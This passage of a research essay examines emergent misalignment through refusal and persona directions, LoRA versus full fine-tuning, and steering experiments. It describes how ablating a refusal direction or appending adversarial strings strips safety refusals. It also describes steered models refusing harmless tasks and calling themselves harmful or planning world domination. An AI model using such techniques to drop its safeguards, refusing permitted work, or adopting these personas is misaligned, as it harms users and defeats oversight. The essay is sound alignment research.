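Some of the best evidence that a direction can control behavior comes from work on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted its mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, and chose the layer and token position where the direction worked best. Ablating this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 95% to 1% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list verbs in the present continuous, saying that doing so would be "illegal and unethical".

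There is also some evidence that ordinary refusals depend on this direction. Certain strings of characters, when appended to a harmful request, stop a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues found that one such string strongly suppressed activity along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat, while random strings of the same length did not. This evidence comes from only one string in one model, but it doesn't rely on steering.

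The direction probably also represents something about the request. In the four models where Arditi and colleagues checked, it already distinguished harmful from harmless requests before the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Safety training may have connected this existing signal to refusal. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction's meaning remains unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues later separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

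Little else about the models changed when Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. The largest model in each family moved by at most 1.4 points on a broad knowledge test, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct often gave the same answers to harmless requests as before. Arditi and colleagues also asked this model which of five requests it should accept. After ablation it still said it should reject a request for instructions for a Molotov cocktail, as the original had, although its reasons no longer made sense. Its account of itself stayed the same even though its behavior had changed almost completely. These are a few examples from a single model, but they suggest that removing a direction can turn off a behavior without replacing the model's character.

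There is little sign here that removing refusal also changes the model's aims, manner or self-description, as a broader change of character should. A supporter of the persona reading could reply that removing refusal still changes the Assistant's character a little, because refusing is part of that character. That is true if "persona" means a single trait.

Emergent misalignment is much more varied than refusal and looks less like one kind of act, which is a good reason to take the persona reading seriously. But breadth across topics doesn't establish that reading, because the refusal direction also works on nearly any topic, from bomb-making to grammar. Evidence for a persona would have to show that *different* traits change together and fit one another.

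Later research found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse 92 to 100% of harmful requests and 93 to 100% of harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but Joad and colleagues report that at lower steering strengths, the directions still gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

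The directions produced different kinds of refusal. The one from requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, while the one from incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion. Ablation revealed differences that steering had not shown. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

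Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder and found that different kinds of refusal share a core of latents, but that many other latents are specific to one style or subject. Wollschläger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. According to *Minionese*, they found families of directions that can control refusal.

An experimenter who recorded only the refusal rate would have found a single control for refusal and missed most of this structure. Measuring only the misalignment rate can hide differences between directions in the same way.

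### What each explanation predicts

Successful steering has three possible explanations besides a persona. The direction may be an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning, steering may only push the model back to ordinary answers, or the direction may represent a behavior rather than a persona. Each of these can explain at least some successful steering, so choosing between them and the persona explanation requires other evidence.

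If the misbehavior comes from a villainous character the model learned about in pre-training, a direction for that character should already exist before the model is fine-tuned on bad advice. The same direction should also control misbehavior in models fine-tuned on quite different data. Both findings would be strong evidence that the direction is not an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning. But they would do little to show that it represents a character rather than a kind of behavior, because the direction for refusal, which is a behavior, also exists before chat training.

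If subtracting a "misalignment" direction removed harmless unusual answers as well as harmful ones, it would probably be restoring ordinary answers in general. The archaic bird names that another model learned to use are an example of such harmless answers. This explanation does not fit as well with the effect of adding the direction to a well-behaved model. Pushing the model away from ordinary answers should make it strange, but there is no obvious reason why it should recommend crimes.

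The most direct evidence about whether a model has a character is whether its self-descriptions match its conduct. But a deceitful character might present itself as honest, so a single claim to be helpful is weak evidence against a persona. Self-descriptions that vary across samples, with no relation to what the model does, would be stronger evidence against one.

More than one explanation can be true at once. Low-rank fine-tuning might force a change that would otherwise take several directions into one, even if the original model already had a direction for villains. The table shows what to expect if each explanation is true on its own.

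| Explanation | Presence before the harmful training | Transfer across datasets | Effect on harmless unusual outputs | Conduct and self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona reading | Yes, learned from characters in the pre-training text | Strong, if the datasets bring out the same character | Little, unless the character would also produce them | Agree, unless the character lies about itself |
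| Artifact of low-rank fine-tuning | No | Weak, because each training run creates its own direction | None from this direction, but low-rank training on a harmless quirk should create one that works as well | No prediction |
| Push back to ordinary answers | Yes, as a general difference between ordinary and unusual answers | Strong, because all the models depart from the same ordinary answers | Large, because steering removes these outputs too | No prediction |
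| Behavior direction | Probably, if the behavior is common in the pre-training text | Strong between datasets that teach the same kind of output, weak otherwise | Little, unless they share a tone or kind of output with the harmful answers | Need not agree |

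## Is the single direction an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Many of the misaligned models in these experiments came from LoRA. If its restriction on weight changes produced the single direction, finding the direction would reveal more about the training method than about any character. The suspicion combines three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others:

- Low rank causes the misalignment. A model that could change all its weights would learn the narrow task and stay harmless elsewhere.
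- Low rank makes the change look one-dimensional. Unrestricted training would spread it over many directions.
- Low rank makes steering work. Adding or removing one direction would do little in a fully fine-tuned model.

Removing a direction also reduces harm in fully fine-tuned models, so the effect of steering isn't an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning does seem to make broad misalignment more likely for some combinations of model and data, but broad misalignment can occur without it.

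### What low rank allows

The layers of a language model multiply vectors by weight matrices. For each matrix *W* that it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to the frozen *W*:

*W* → *W* + *BA*

If *W* is *m* by *n*, then *B* is *m* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *n*, where *r* is the rank. LoRA trains *mr* + *rn* numbers per matrix, while full fine-tuning trains all *mn*. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix and a rank of 32, that is 327,680 numbers instead of about 26 million. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave different structures in the weights even when they do equally well on the training task, so it is reasonable to worry that the single direction is an artifact of LoRA.

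For an input *x*, the adapted matrix gives:

(*W* + *BA*)*x* = *Wx* + (*a*₁*·x*)*b*₁ + … + (*a*ᵣ*·x*)*b*ᵣ

Here *b*₁ to *b*ᵣ are the columns of *B*, and *a*₁ to *a*ᵣ are the rows of *A*. For any input, the added part is a weighted sum of the columns of *B*. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes each term as a kind of steering, in which *b* is the direction and *a·x* sets the strength for that input.

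A rank-1 adapter adds only one term, *s*(*x*)*b*, where *s*(*x*) = *a·x*. For example, if *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (1, 2), the adapter adds (3, 6) for the input (3, 4) and (−1, −2) for the input (−1, 5). Both are multiples of *b*. This matrix's outputs with and without the adapter therefore differ along exactly one direction, whatever the training data was about.

This guarantee covers only the output of one matrix, and researchers often put adapters on many matrices in every layer. In the 48-layer model that Nadaf studied, two matrices per layer write into the residual stream. Rank-32 adapters on all of them could write along as many as 48 × 2 × 32 = 3,072 independent directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Later layers also transform what earlier ones write, so even a single rank-1 adapter can cause changes in many directions in later layers. If a model with rank-32 adapters throughout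 changes mainly along one direction, the rank limit doesn't explain why.

### Does LoRA training amount to adding a constant vector?

LoRA training could still end up using far fewer directions than its rank allows. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where narrow training changes a model's answers to quite different questions. For example, a model that learns to pick the riskier of two options, without seeing them labeled as risky, may later describe itself as a risk-taker.

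In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma 3 12B with a rank-64 adapter on one matrix in one layer. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost all of the 780 pairs of these vectors, the two vectors lay along nearly the same line, so training had used about one of the 64 possible directions.

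They also averaged these vectors and added the result to the original model as a fixed steering vector. This reproduced some of the adapter's effect, though less reliably. A steering vector they trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where neither method generalized well.

In these tasks, the change was one-dimensional although the rank allowed many more dimensions, so a single shift was apparently enough to lower the training loss. But none of the tasks involved emergent misalignment, and Wang, Engels and colleagues measured only adapters on a single layer, which they didn't compare with full fine-tuning. When they retrained a vector for the same task with another random seed, it often pointed in quite a different direction. Training can therefore find one direction even when others would also work.

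Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a constant shift in emergently misaligned models too. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned. For each model, they averaged the change in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text and steered the model with a scaled-up version of that average. The output resembled the training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

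Their explanation is that narrow training examples all share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this on three small models trained on false facts. In each, they found the average change that training made to the activations and reset the component along that direction to its value in the original model. Loss on the training data rose in all three models, and loss on ordinary text fell in two. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training examples weakened the constant shift considerably. Low rank alone wouldn't explain why so little unrelated data has this effect, so the constant shift seems to be at least partly an artifact of narrow data.

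In other settings, a single vector can reproduce much of the effect of unrestricted training. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, nearly matched the performance of full fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

### Does misalignment depend on the rank?

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested early on whether low rank causes the misalignment itself. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposes that LoRA gives the model too little capacity to build task-specific features, so training instead amplifies a persona already latent in the model that prefers insecure code. Cundy calls this "method-acting". If this is right, misalignment should be low at very low ranks, where the model learns little, and at very high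 ranks, where it can learn the task directly.

Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. Higher ranks learned the task better, and misalignment did peak in the middle, at a rank of about 50. But the result is fragile, for reasons that he mostly gives himself:

- The misalignment rate was only about 2%.
- Two of the questions, about making a quick buck and about the model's wish, accounted for most of the effect. Other questions showed different patterns.
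- Misalignment remained statistically significant at high ranks, where his hypothesis predicts that it should largely disappear.
- To save memory, he stored the weights in 4-bit precision at the five ranks above 192, so those runs differ in more than rank.
- Models that learned the task better more often answered in code, which the judge tends to score as incoherent. This could lower the measured rate at high ranks even if the models' attitudes stayed the same.

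Memory limits also prevented him from running full fine-tuning, which would have been the most informative comparison.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning, for the same number of steps, and asked each model the usual eight questions. Over four training runs per method, the chat version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The version with only pre-training showed the same contrast at lower rates. Control models trained on secure code had misalignment rates close to zero. In one of the four pairs of runs, neither method produced much misalignment.

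The main LoRA and full fine-tuning runs used different learning rates (the size of each training step) and different training software. When Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA with the same software and learning rate as full fine-tuning, the gap was just as large, at 3.5% for LoRA against 0.1% for full fine-tuning. The tendency to answer in code is a more serious problem. One of the fully fine-tuned models gave 702 of its 800 answers in code and only 87 in coherent prose, so there were few answers in which misalignment could appear. A lower learning rate gave 429 coherent prose answers, and seven of all 800 answers were misaligned, compared with one for the secure-code control. Full fine-tuning may have a small effect too, but it is well below LoRA's.

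The results across ranks depend heavily on the learning rate. The table shows the misalignment rate after training on insecure code, from one run per setting.

| Learning rate | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.00001 | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.00003 | 3.8% | 0.6% |

At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 model hadn't learned to write code. At the middle learning rate, misalignment fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 64, with no peak near rank 50. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the pattern to how far an adapter trains, which depends on both rank and learning rate. Too little training could also explain the low misalignment at the smallest ranks in Cundy's sweep, although he used a different version of the model. The decline with rank may itself be specific to certain models, since misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions stayed at or below about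 2% at every rank.

There has been a similar dispute about subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats. Earlier work found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect was instead strongest at rank 1. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time at rank 1, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning.

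Feng and colleagues then showed that low rank is just one way to get this result. A rank-256 student barely acquired the preference from 10,000 examples, but acquired it when they added a penalty that keeps weight changes small. More varied training data also strengthened the effect. Subliminal learning seems to depend on restriction of any kind, which favors simple solutions.

It is unclear whether that carries over to emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt penalized weight changes during full fine-tuning on insecure code, and misalignment stayed near 1% or below at every penalty strength. But at the two stronger settings the model no longer wrote insecure code, so those runs can't show what happens when a restricted model learns the task.

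### Broad harm without low rank

The strongest objection to blaming low rank is that full fine-tuning on other data also produces a lot of misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the same chat model on bad medical advice, 22% of its answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 25% after LoRA. With good medical advice, 1% or less were misaligned under either method. They also cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on harmful advice misaligned models of up to 14 billion parameters.

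Even for insecure code, the low rate after full fine-tuning may not extend to other models. Li and colleagues list all 12 of their misaligned models as fully fine-tuned, including four trained on insecure code. One of those entries is doubtful, because it cites the recipe of Betley and colleagues, who used rank-32 LoRA on that model. On 2,000 ordinary prompts, the four models' answers averaged 28 on a 0-to-100 scale of evilness, compared with 50 for models instructed to be evil. Li and colleagues don't report the original models' average on the same prompts, so part of the 28 may not come from training. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on insecure code, but as Drake and Eberstadt note, it is unclear from the published account whether that training changed all the weights.

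Reinforcement learning can also make a model broadly harmful. Li and colleagues cite a case in which training rewarded a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning. These results show that a model can become misaligned without imitating harmful examples. They are weaker evidence about rank, because developers can use LoRA for reinforcement learning too.

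So low rank is not a necessary cause. It can determine whether broad harm emerges when the data only weakly promotes it, as insecure code does in Qwen2.5-32B, but it makes little difference when the data promotes it strongly.

### Does steering work in fully fine-tuned models?

If a single direction mattered only because of LoRA, removing one from a fully fine-tuned model should have little effect. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and computed a direction from its misaligned and aligned answers. Ablating that direction in a few layers reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. Li and colleagues also found a reduction, from 4.5% to 1.3%, in a fully fine-tuned Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, but they report no random-direction control.

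About half the misalignment remained in the first of these experiments, so the direction explains only part of it. Drake and Eberstadt also broke the weight changes from that training into components and restored them a few at a time, starting with the largest. Misalignment rose gradually as they restored more components. Full fine-tuning had evidently spread the change across many components, but one direction in the activations still accounted for a large part of the misalignment.

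Drake and Eberstadt also repeated the full fine-tuning on bad medical advice while constantly pushing the activations away from the misalignment direction, then stopped pushing before they tested the models. Misalignment unexpectedly rose from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one, averaged over three runs. Pushes along random directions lowered the rate, so disturbance alone can't explain the rise.

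Training seems to compensate for the push. Suppose that fitting the data requires a shift of 2 along the direction. If the experimenter subtracts 1 throughout training, the weights have to supply a shift of 3, and all of it remains when the subtraction stops. This compensation is good evidence that unrestricted training on bad medical advice uses the direction. It doesn't show that the direction represents a character, since training would compensate in the same way along any direction that helps fit the data.

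Drake and Eberstadt also tried the opposite with insecure code, pushing activations toward the direction during full fine-tuning. Misalignment stayed at 0.5%, the same as without the push. They conclude that moving activations along the direction during training is not enough to make the model misaligned. But if training compensates for the push, the weights have less to learn, so we wouldn't expect misalignment after the push stops.

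### How much of the direction comes from LoRA?

Steering works without LoRA, but a particular direction may still reflect the training that produced it. Drake and Eberstadt took the misalignment direction from models trained on insecure code with LoRA and added it to a model that shared only its pre-training with the source. This "transplant" had small but real effects. It gave 2.8% misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs, against about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth run because its model gave only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to compute a direction. On 20 further questions, the transplant gave 6.3%, against 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% without steering.

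In the original chat model, steering along the same direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800. Drake and Eberstadt also computed a vector by instructing that model to be evil, with no fine-tuning. At equal length, this vector produced 11.5% misaligned answers. They suggest, but did not test, that the first direction includes components specific to the LoRA-trained model that don't represent misalignment in the original model.

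Their analysis of the weights fits this suspicion. For insecure code, LoRA's weight changes lay along the misalignment direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. LoRA may seem to strengthen the persona partly because the direction itself came from models trained with LoRA. They had predicted the same concentration along the vector from the "evil" instructions, but there the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.5 for every method and dataset.

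The problem could be worse for directions taken from rank-1 adapters, which have a single direction at each adapted matrix by construction. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Anna Soligo and colleagues took a misalignment direction from such a model in 2025 and used it to steer the original model and to ablate misalignment in two other fine-tuned versions. The adapter's rank does not guarantee that the direction would work in those other models.

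### Why a character could be the cheap solution

Under Cundy's hypothesis, the single direction could be an artifact of low-rank fine-tuning and still represent a persona. If training can make only limited changes to the model, strengthening a character that already exists may be the easiest way to make insecure code more likely. That restriction would explain why training brought out the character, which would in turn explain why the harm is so broad.

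The idea doesn't strictly depend on LoRA, because a general change can be easier to learn than a narrow one even when training can change every weight. Soligo and colleagues argue this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). A model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and when not to give it. Feng and colleagues report that Soligo's team trained such a model by adding a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the team found that the broad solution had a lower loss and was more stable.

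Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied the training schedule to look for solutions that fit the narrow data equally well but left the model better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Their search doesn't rule out a narrow solution, and full fine-tuning on insecure code seems to have produced one in Qwen2.5-32B without any penalty. Whether the broad solution is easier therefore depends on the data, the model and the training method.

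Drake and Eberstadt tested more directly whether the misalignment direction gives a model an easy way to fit insecure code. In the original chat model, moving activations along the direction lowered the loss on insecure code, while moving them along a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, moving activations along the misalignment direction hardly changed the loss, presumably because the model had learned the task in another way.

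They then trained with LoRA while ablating the direction at every step, so that the adapter couldn't benefit from it. When they tested the resulting models without the ablation, misalignment was between 0.8% and 1.6%, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% for models trained with a random direction ablated. The models still wrote nearly as much insecure code. So LoRA can learn the task without the direction, but it uses the direction when available.

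These experiments support one part of Cundy's hypothesis, that the direction is an easy way for fine-tuning to lower the loss. They are much less clear about whether the direction represents a malicious character. It also lowered the loss on *secure* code, with a slope about 70% as steep as for insecure code (0.37 against 0.52). A direction that represented a malicious programmer should make secure code less likely, so much of the drop in loss probably had nothing to do with malice. It may have more to do with something both datasets share, such as answering in code instead of prose.

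## Did the direction exist before the harmful fine-tuning?

A direction computed from a misaligned model may be a product of the training that made the model misaligned. If a direction computed from the model before that training controls the later misalignment, the training must have used something the model already had, as the persona reading requires.

Every vector in the activation space exists from the start, so the question is whether the original model's activations already tracked something along the direction and whether its later layers already responded to it. Wang and colleagues' latent #10 meets much of this description, because it could steer the ordinary GPT-4o, but they found it by looking at misaligned models. Nadaf chose his directions without using a misaligned model.

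### The same words from two speakers

Nadaf worked with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. In each domain he went through the same steps:

1. The model answered 12 user prompts under a neutral system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that didn't describe any speaker.
2. The model then read each answer twice. One system prompt described the speaker in terms such as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance". The other described a carefully cautious and helpful writer.
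3. At each of 24 middle layers, Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracted the cautious average from the reckless one.
4. This gave 12 × 24 = 288 difference vectors, and he kept the four perpendicular directions that captured the most of them.

The result is a four-dimensional subspace, meaning all the vectors that combinations of those four directions can produce. Nadaf calls it a persona subspace.

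An automatic check confirmed that the answer's tokens were identical in both readings. Unlike an ordinary difference of means, this method therefore can't pick up differences in what two sets of answers say. Any difference between the readings comes from the two descriptions of the speaker, which still differ in wording and sometimes in length. Nadaf also points out that a model may encode a description without acting on it.

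To compare two domains, he took the four directions *u*₁ to *u*₄ of one and *w*₁ to *w*₄ of the other, and calculated:

overlap = ¼ × the sum of (*uᵢ·wⱼ*)² over all 16 pairs

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by 4/5,120 on average, or about 0.0008. The overlap for the six pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545 and averaged 0.513, which is 657 times the random average.

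This large a margin over chance is less impressive than it sounds, because the persona prompts share a sentence frame and all contrast reckless with cautious guidance. We would expect a large overlap if the model handles the descriptions even slightly alike. Nadaf's two control contrasts also far exceeded chance. Prompts contrasting writing styles, such as formal and casual, overlapped across domains at 0.801, and prompts contrasting subjects overlapped at 0.455.

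Nadaf tested whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace. He merged the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for each contrast (persona, style and topic). The persona core overlapped the style core at 0.182 and the topic core at 0.097, both under the 0.30 limit he had set in advance. About 82% of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core.

The average overlap of 0.182 across eight dimensions adds up to about one and a half dimensions, and Nadaf reports that only one or two directions contribute appreciably to it. So one or two directions in the persona core must lie largely within the style core. Steering uses a single direction, and the 82% figure can't show whether that direction is mostly style.

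### Removing and adding the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He removed the subspaces by ablating each of their directions, first while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, and then, in a separate test, in a model that was already misaligned. He also added only each layer's leading direction to the original model. The table gives the misalignment rates.

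| Intervention | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning (27.7% without removal) | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed after fine-tuning, while the model answers (27.9% without removal) | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Added to the original model at the highest strength that kept answers coherent | 45.4% | 0.0% |

Nadaf also found a drop to zero when he trained on extreme-sports advice (from 25.9% to 0.0%). The drop persisted when he first removed the part of the subspace that overlaps with a general "assistant" direction. But the random control is weak, because four random directions hold on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length, while the persona directions hold much more. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish this subspace from others that the model uses just as heavily, and Nadaf acknowledges that he didn't run a control with such a subspace.

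Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The fine-tuned model normally gave bad advice on 90.2% of questions in its own domain, but with the subspace removed it did so on 0.0%. A model that hasn't learned to give bad financial advice has nothing to generalize, so the absence of broad misalignment is much less surprising. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation during LoRA training is a clearer case of prevention because their models still learned the coding task, although the ablated direction came from misaligned models.

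The zero has another possible explanation. Nadaf restored the subspace before testing and never tested the trained model with it still removed. The model might have learned to give bad advice without the subspace, and the restored activity, which had never moved away from "cautious", might then have suppressed that behavior. In that case the subspace would still have a causal role, but the result would not show that misalignment can't form without it.

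Removing the subspace might also have cut other abilities, such as portraying any bad character, even in fiction. Nadaf didn't test this. He did test it for a different intervention, which kept fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions taken from the weight changes of misaligned models. The model's score for depicting a capable bad author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 when random directions were blocked instead, while its misalignment rate only fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. This hints that misalignment and the portrayal of bad characters share some mechanisms, but Nadaf hasn't measured whether those weight directions correspond to the subspace in the activations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can itself damage a model's ability to play varied characters, so this kind of test also needs a comparison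 with the misaligned model without the intervention.

Removing the subspace after training gives a better idea of how much of the finished model's harm depends on it. The misalignment rate fell by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 52%. Nadaf can't tell whether the remaining harm arises outside the subspace or whether removal at three layers is too weak to eliminate the subspace's effect.

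When he added the leading direction to the original model, he scaled the push to the typical length of the activations at each layer. A push of 15% of that length gave 0.3% misaligned answers, 20% gave 5.6%, 25% gave 19.8% and 30% gave 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers coherent. At 50%, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any strength that left the answers coherent. This shows that the original model already responds to the direction. The harmful answers are not very surprising, however, because the direction was computed from descriptions of a harmful adviser.

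Fine-tuning apparently doesn't need to update weights along the subspace directly to cause misalignment. When Nadaf blocked those updates, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Training could still alter activity in the subspace indirectly, by changing the input to later layers. When he allowed only updates along the subspace, the rate was 11.5%, so those few directions were enough to produce some misalignment, but at less than half the full rate.

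He also looked for the effect in the first training step. In 69% of groups of related prompts, that step increased the model's preference for misaligned answers slightly more on insecure code than on the same code with an educational request. The difference was about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and a first step on harmless chat data increased the preference even more. This calculation doesn't involve the persona subspace, so it is at most evidence that the original model is sensitive to the difference in intent.

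### Is "reckless" a character or a trait?

Nadaf reads the subspace as the model's guess about who is writing, but his prompts support a narrower description. They vary only how reckless or cautious the writer is, and don't give the writer any aims, manner or self-image. They also define the writer entirely by output, as in "a writer who gives harmful guidance", so the difference vectors could represent "this advice is harmful" just as easily as "this person is reckless". Prompts that labeled the advice harmful without mentioning a writer would help to separate the two, but Nadaf's control contrasts cover only style and subject.

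The steered model's answers suggest that the direction affects more than advice. At the highest steering strength that kept its answers coherent, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of the eight standard questions, several of which don't ask for advice. A direction that represented only bad advice should have less effect on those. But a general tendency toward harmful content would affect them too, and Nadaf reports how often the answers were misaligned, not whether they express the same aims or describe the same kind of speaker. His evidence fits a trait or a behavior direction at least as well as it fits an integrated character.

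### Latents in four other models

Vetter and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal and security advice, and separately on good advice from the same domains. They then compared latent activity in the two versions, using sparse autoencoders released by other researchers, and hand-picked 25 to 39 candidate latents per model. Unlike Nadaf's, their choice of latents therefore depended on misaligned models. But they steered the well-behaved models to try to induce misalignment, so wherever this worked, a model without the harmful training already responded to the direction.

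| Model | Vetter and colleagues' label for the strongest latent | Steering | Harmful fine-tuning, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The Gemma 3 latent fits the persona reading best. It activates on attempts to talk an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, and when steered with it, the model called itself a "harmful assistant" and described cruel plans, though it sometimes added that these were hypothetical. By contrast, steering Gemma 2 with its three strongest latents on the same prompt produced declarations of world domination, strict views on how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilization. A model can evidently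 have several directions that produce misaligned answers, and these three don't look like one character.

The latents that induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen also failed to suppress it consistently when subtracted. By contrast, subtracting the world-domination latent brought misalignment in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 close to 1% on all three datasets. The strongest inducers could therefore produce harm without being the main cause of the fine-tuned models' misalignment.

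To find out what the latents respond to, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and, for each of 23 effective latents, looked at the thousand documents that activated it most. The documents came from an open pre-training corpus, as a stand-in for the models' own undisclosed data. Many of the top documents were about villains, often from fan pages about fictional characters. Others dealt with coercion and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and vigilante reports that framed violence as self-defense. Latents related to sarcasm responded to texts that had little in common besides irony and mockery.

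The persona reading predicts the villains, while the sarcasm latents look more like representations of tone. Neither result shows where the latents came from, since a document can activate a latent strongly without having helped create it.

Vetter and colleagues next tried to cause misalignment by fine-tuning on the retrieved documents themselves. For three latents, they turned the documents into answers to matching questions, keeping the human-written content and tone. This produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents led to 4.0% misalignment.

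One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role rather than teaching the model a new one, and that data in the form of assistant answers does this efficiently. A simpler possibility is that the model directly imitates the assistant's bad answers in the new pairs, without taking on a persona.

The failure of the web documents shouldn't be attributed to their human authorship either, because Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models fine-tuned on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Part of the misalignment may therefore come from training that weakens the model's earlier safety training, regardless of what kind of person seems to have written the answers.

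### How far back do the directions go?

All of these experiments used models that had already been post-trained. Nadaf's subspace might have formed during post-training, when a model learns to prefer careful answers over reckless ones, rather than from characters in the pre-training text. He thinks the most valuable measurement he didn't make would be to repeat his extraction on a base model, which has only been pre-trained.

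Moskvoretskii and colleagues made a related measurement for single traits, using 17 snapshots of the open model OLMo-3-7B taken during pre-training. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation as an "evil" direction, and found directions for sycophancy, impoliteness and humor the same way.

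Directions could be extracted after only 0.22% of the training, roughly as soon as the model could write coherently enough for the method to work. Some of these early directions still steered the finished chat model. Random directions, and directions computed after shuffling the labels "malicious" and "kind", had almost no effect. So post-training can't be the only source of the evil direction in this model.

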